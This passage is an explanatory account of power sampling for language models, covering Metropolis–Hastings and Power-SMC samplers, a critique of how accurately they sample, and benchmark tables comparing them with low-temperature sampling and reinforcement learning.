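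### Sampling from a sharpened joint distribution

Power sampling draws from the model's distribution over whole texts, raised to a power. It is a middle ground between plain sampling and searching for the single most probable text. The hope is that a model's more probable answers to a hard question are more often correct. Karan and Du tested this with a power of 4.

Sampling from this distribution directly would require a sum over all texts, so the software uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. It writes a block of 192 tokens and then revises everything written so far, usually ten times, before adding the next block. For each revision, it picks a random position, rewrites the text from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version.

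The acceptance rule compares the sharpened probabilities of the two versions and corrects for how likely the software is to propose each. In the two-token language with a power of 2, suppose the software rewrites the text from the start using the model's own probabilities. It always accepts a change from Ax to Bc, and accepts the reverse change half the time. After enough revisions, B comes first with probability 0.57.

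The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
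| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and did better on programming, without any reward or further training. But ordinary low-temperature sampling accounts for about three quarters of the gain on mathematics. Power sampling also generates almost nine times as many tokens.

*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later method that extends many texts in parallel and regularly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. Revisions can also get stuck near one likely text. To address this, *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) adds a second, less sharpened process that explores more freely, and lets the two processes swap texts.

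It is doubtful that these methods sample from the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined them at realistic amounts of computation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 parallel texts, a handful carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six different beginnings. Changing the power hardly changed how probable the texts were.

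They therefore tried a cruder method, in which they generated 16 texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. They also trained models to match the sharpened distribution itself, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a reward proportional to each text's log-probability under the original model. The optimum is then exactly the original distribution raised to a power, which follows from the formula for the best reward-trained model.

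| Model and test | Plain | Temperature 0.25 | Power-SMC | Keep the most probable | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, science | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 32.6 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

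On mathematics, the crude method performed nearly as well as Power-SMC, which suggests that the benefit comes from selecting probable texts and depends little on matching the exact distribution. Sampling closer to the target distribution helped one model and not the other. The untuned Qwen model's answers became very short, because each additional token lowers a text's probability. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the approximate samplers avoid this problem only because they don't sample accurately from the target distribution. Consistent with this, Karan and Du's sampler produced slightly longer answers than plain sampling, averaging 679 tokens against 600.

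Sharpening can also make results worse when a user asks a question many times and takes the most common answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that this voting needs varied attempts, and that repeated attempts can settle on a stable but wrong consensus. Suppose the texts in the two-token language are attempts at a problem. Ax, Ay and Az reach the right answer by different routes, and Bc reaches a wrong one. Plain sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so the right answer wins a large vote. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts reduces that to 43%, so the wrong answer wins.
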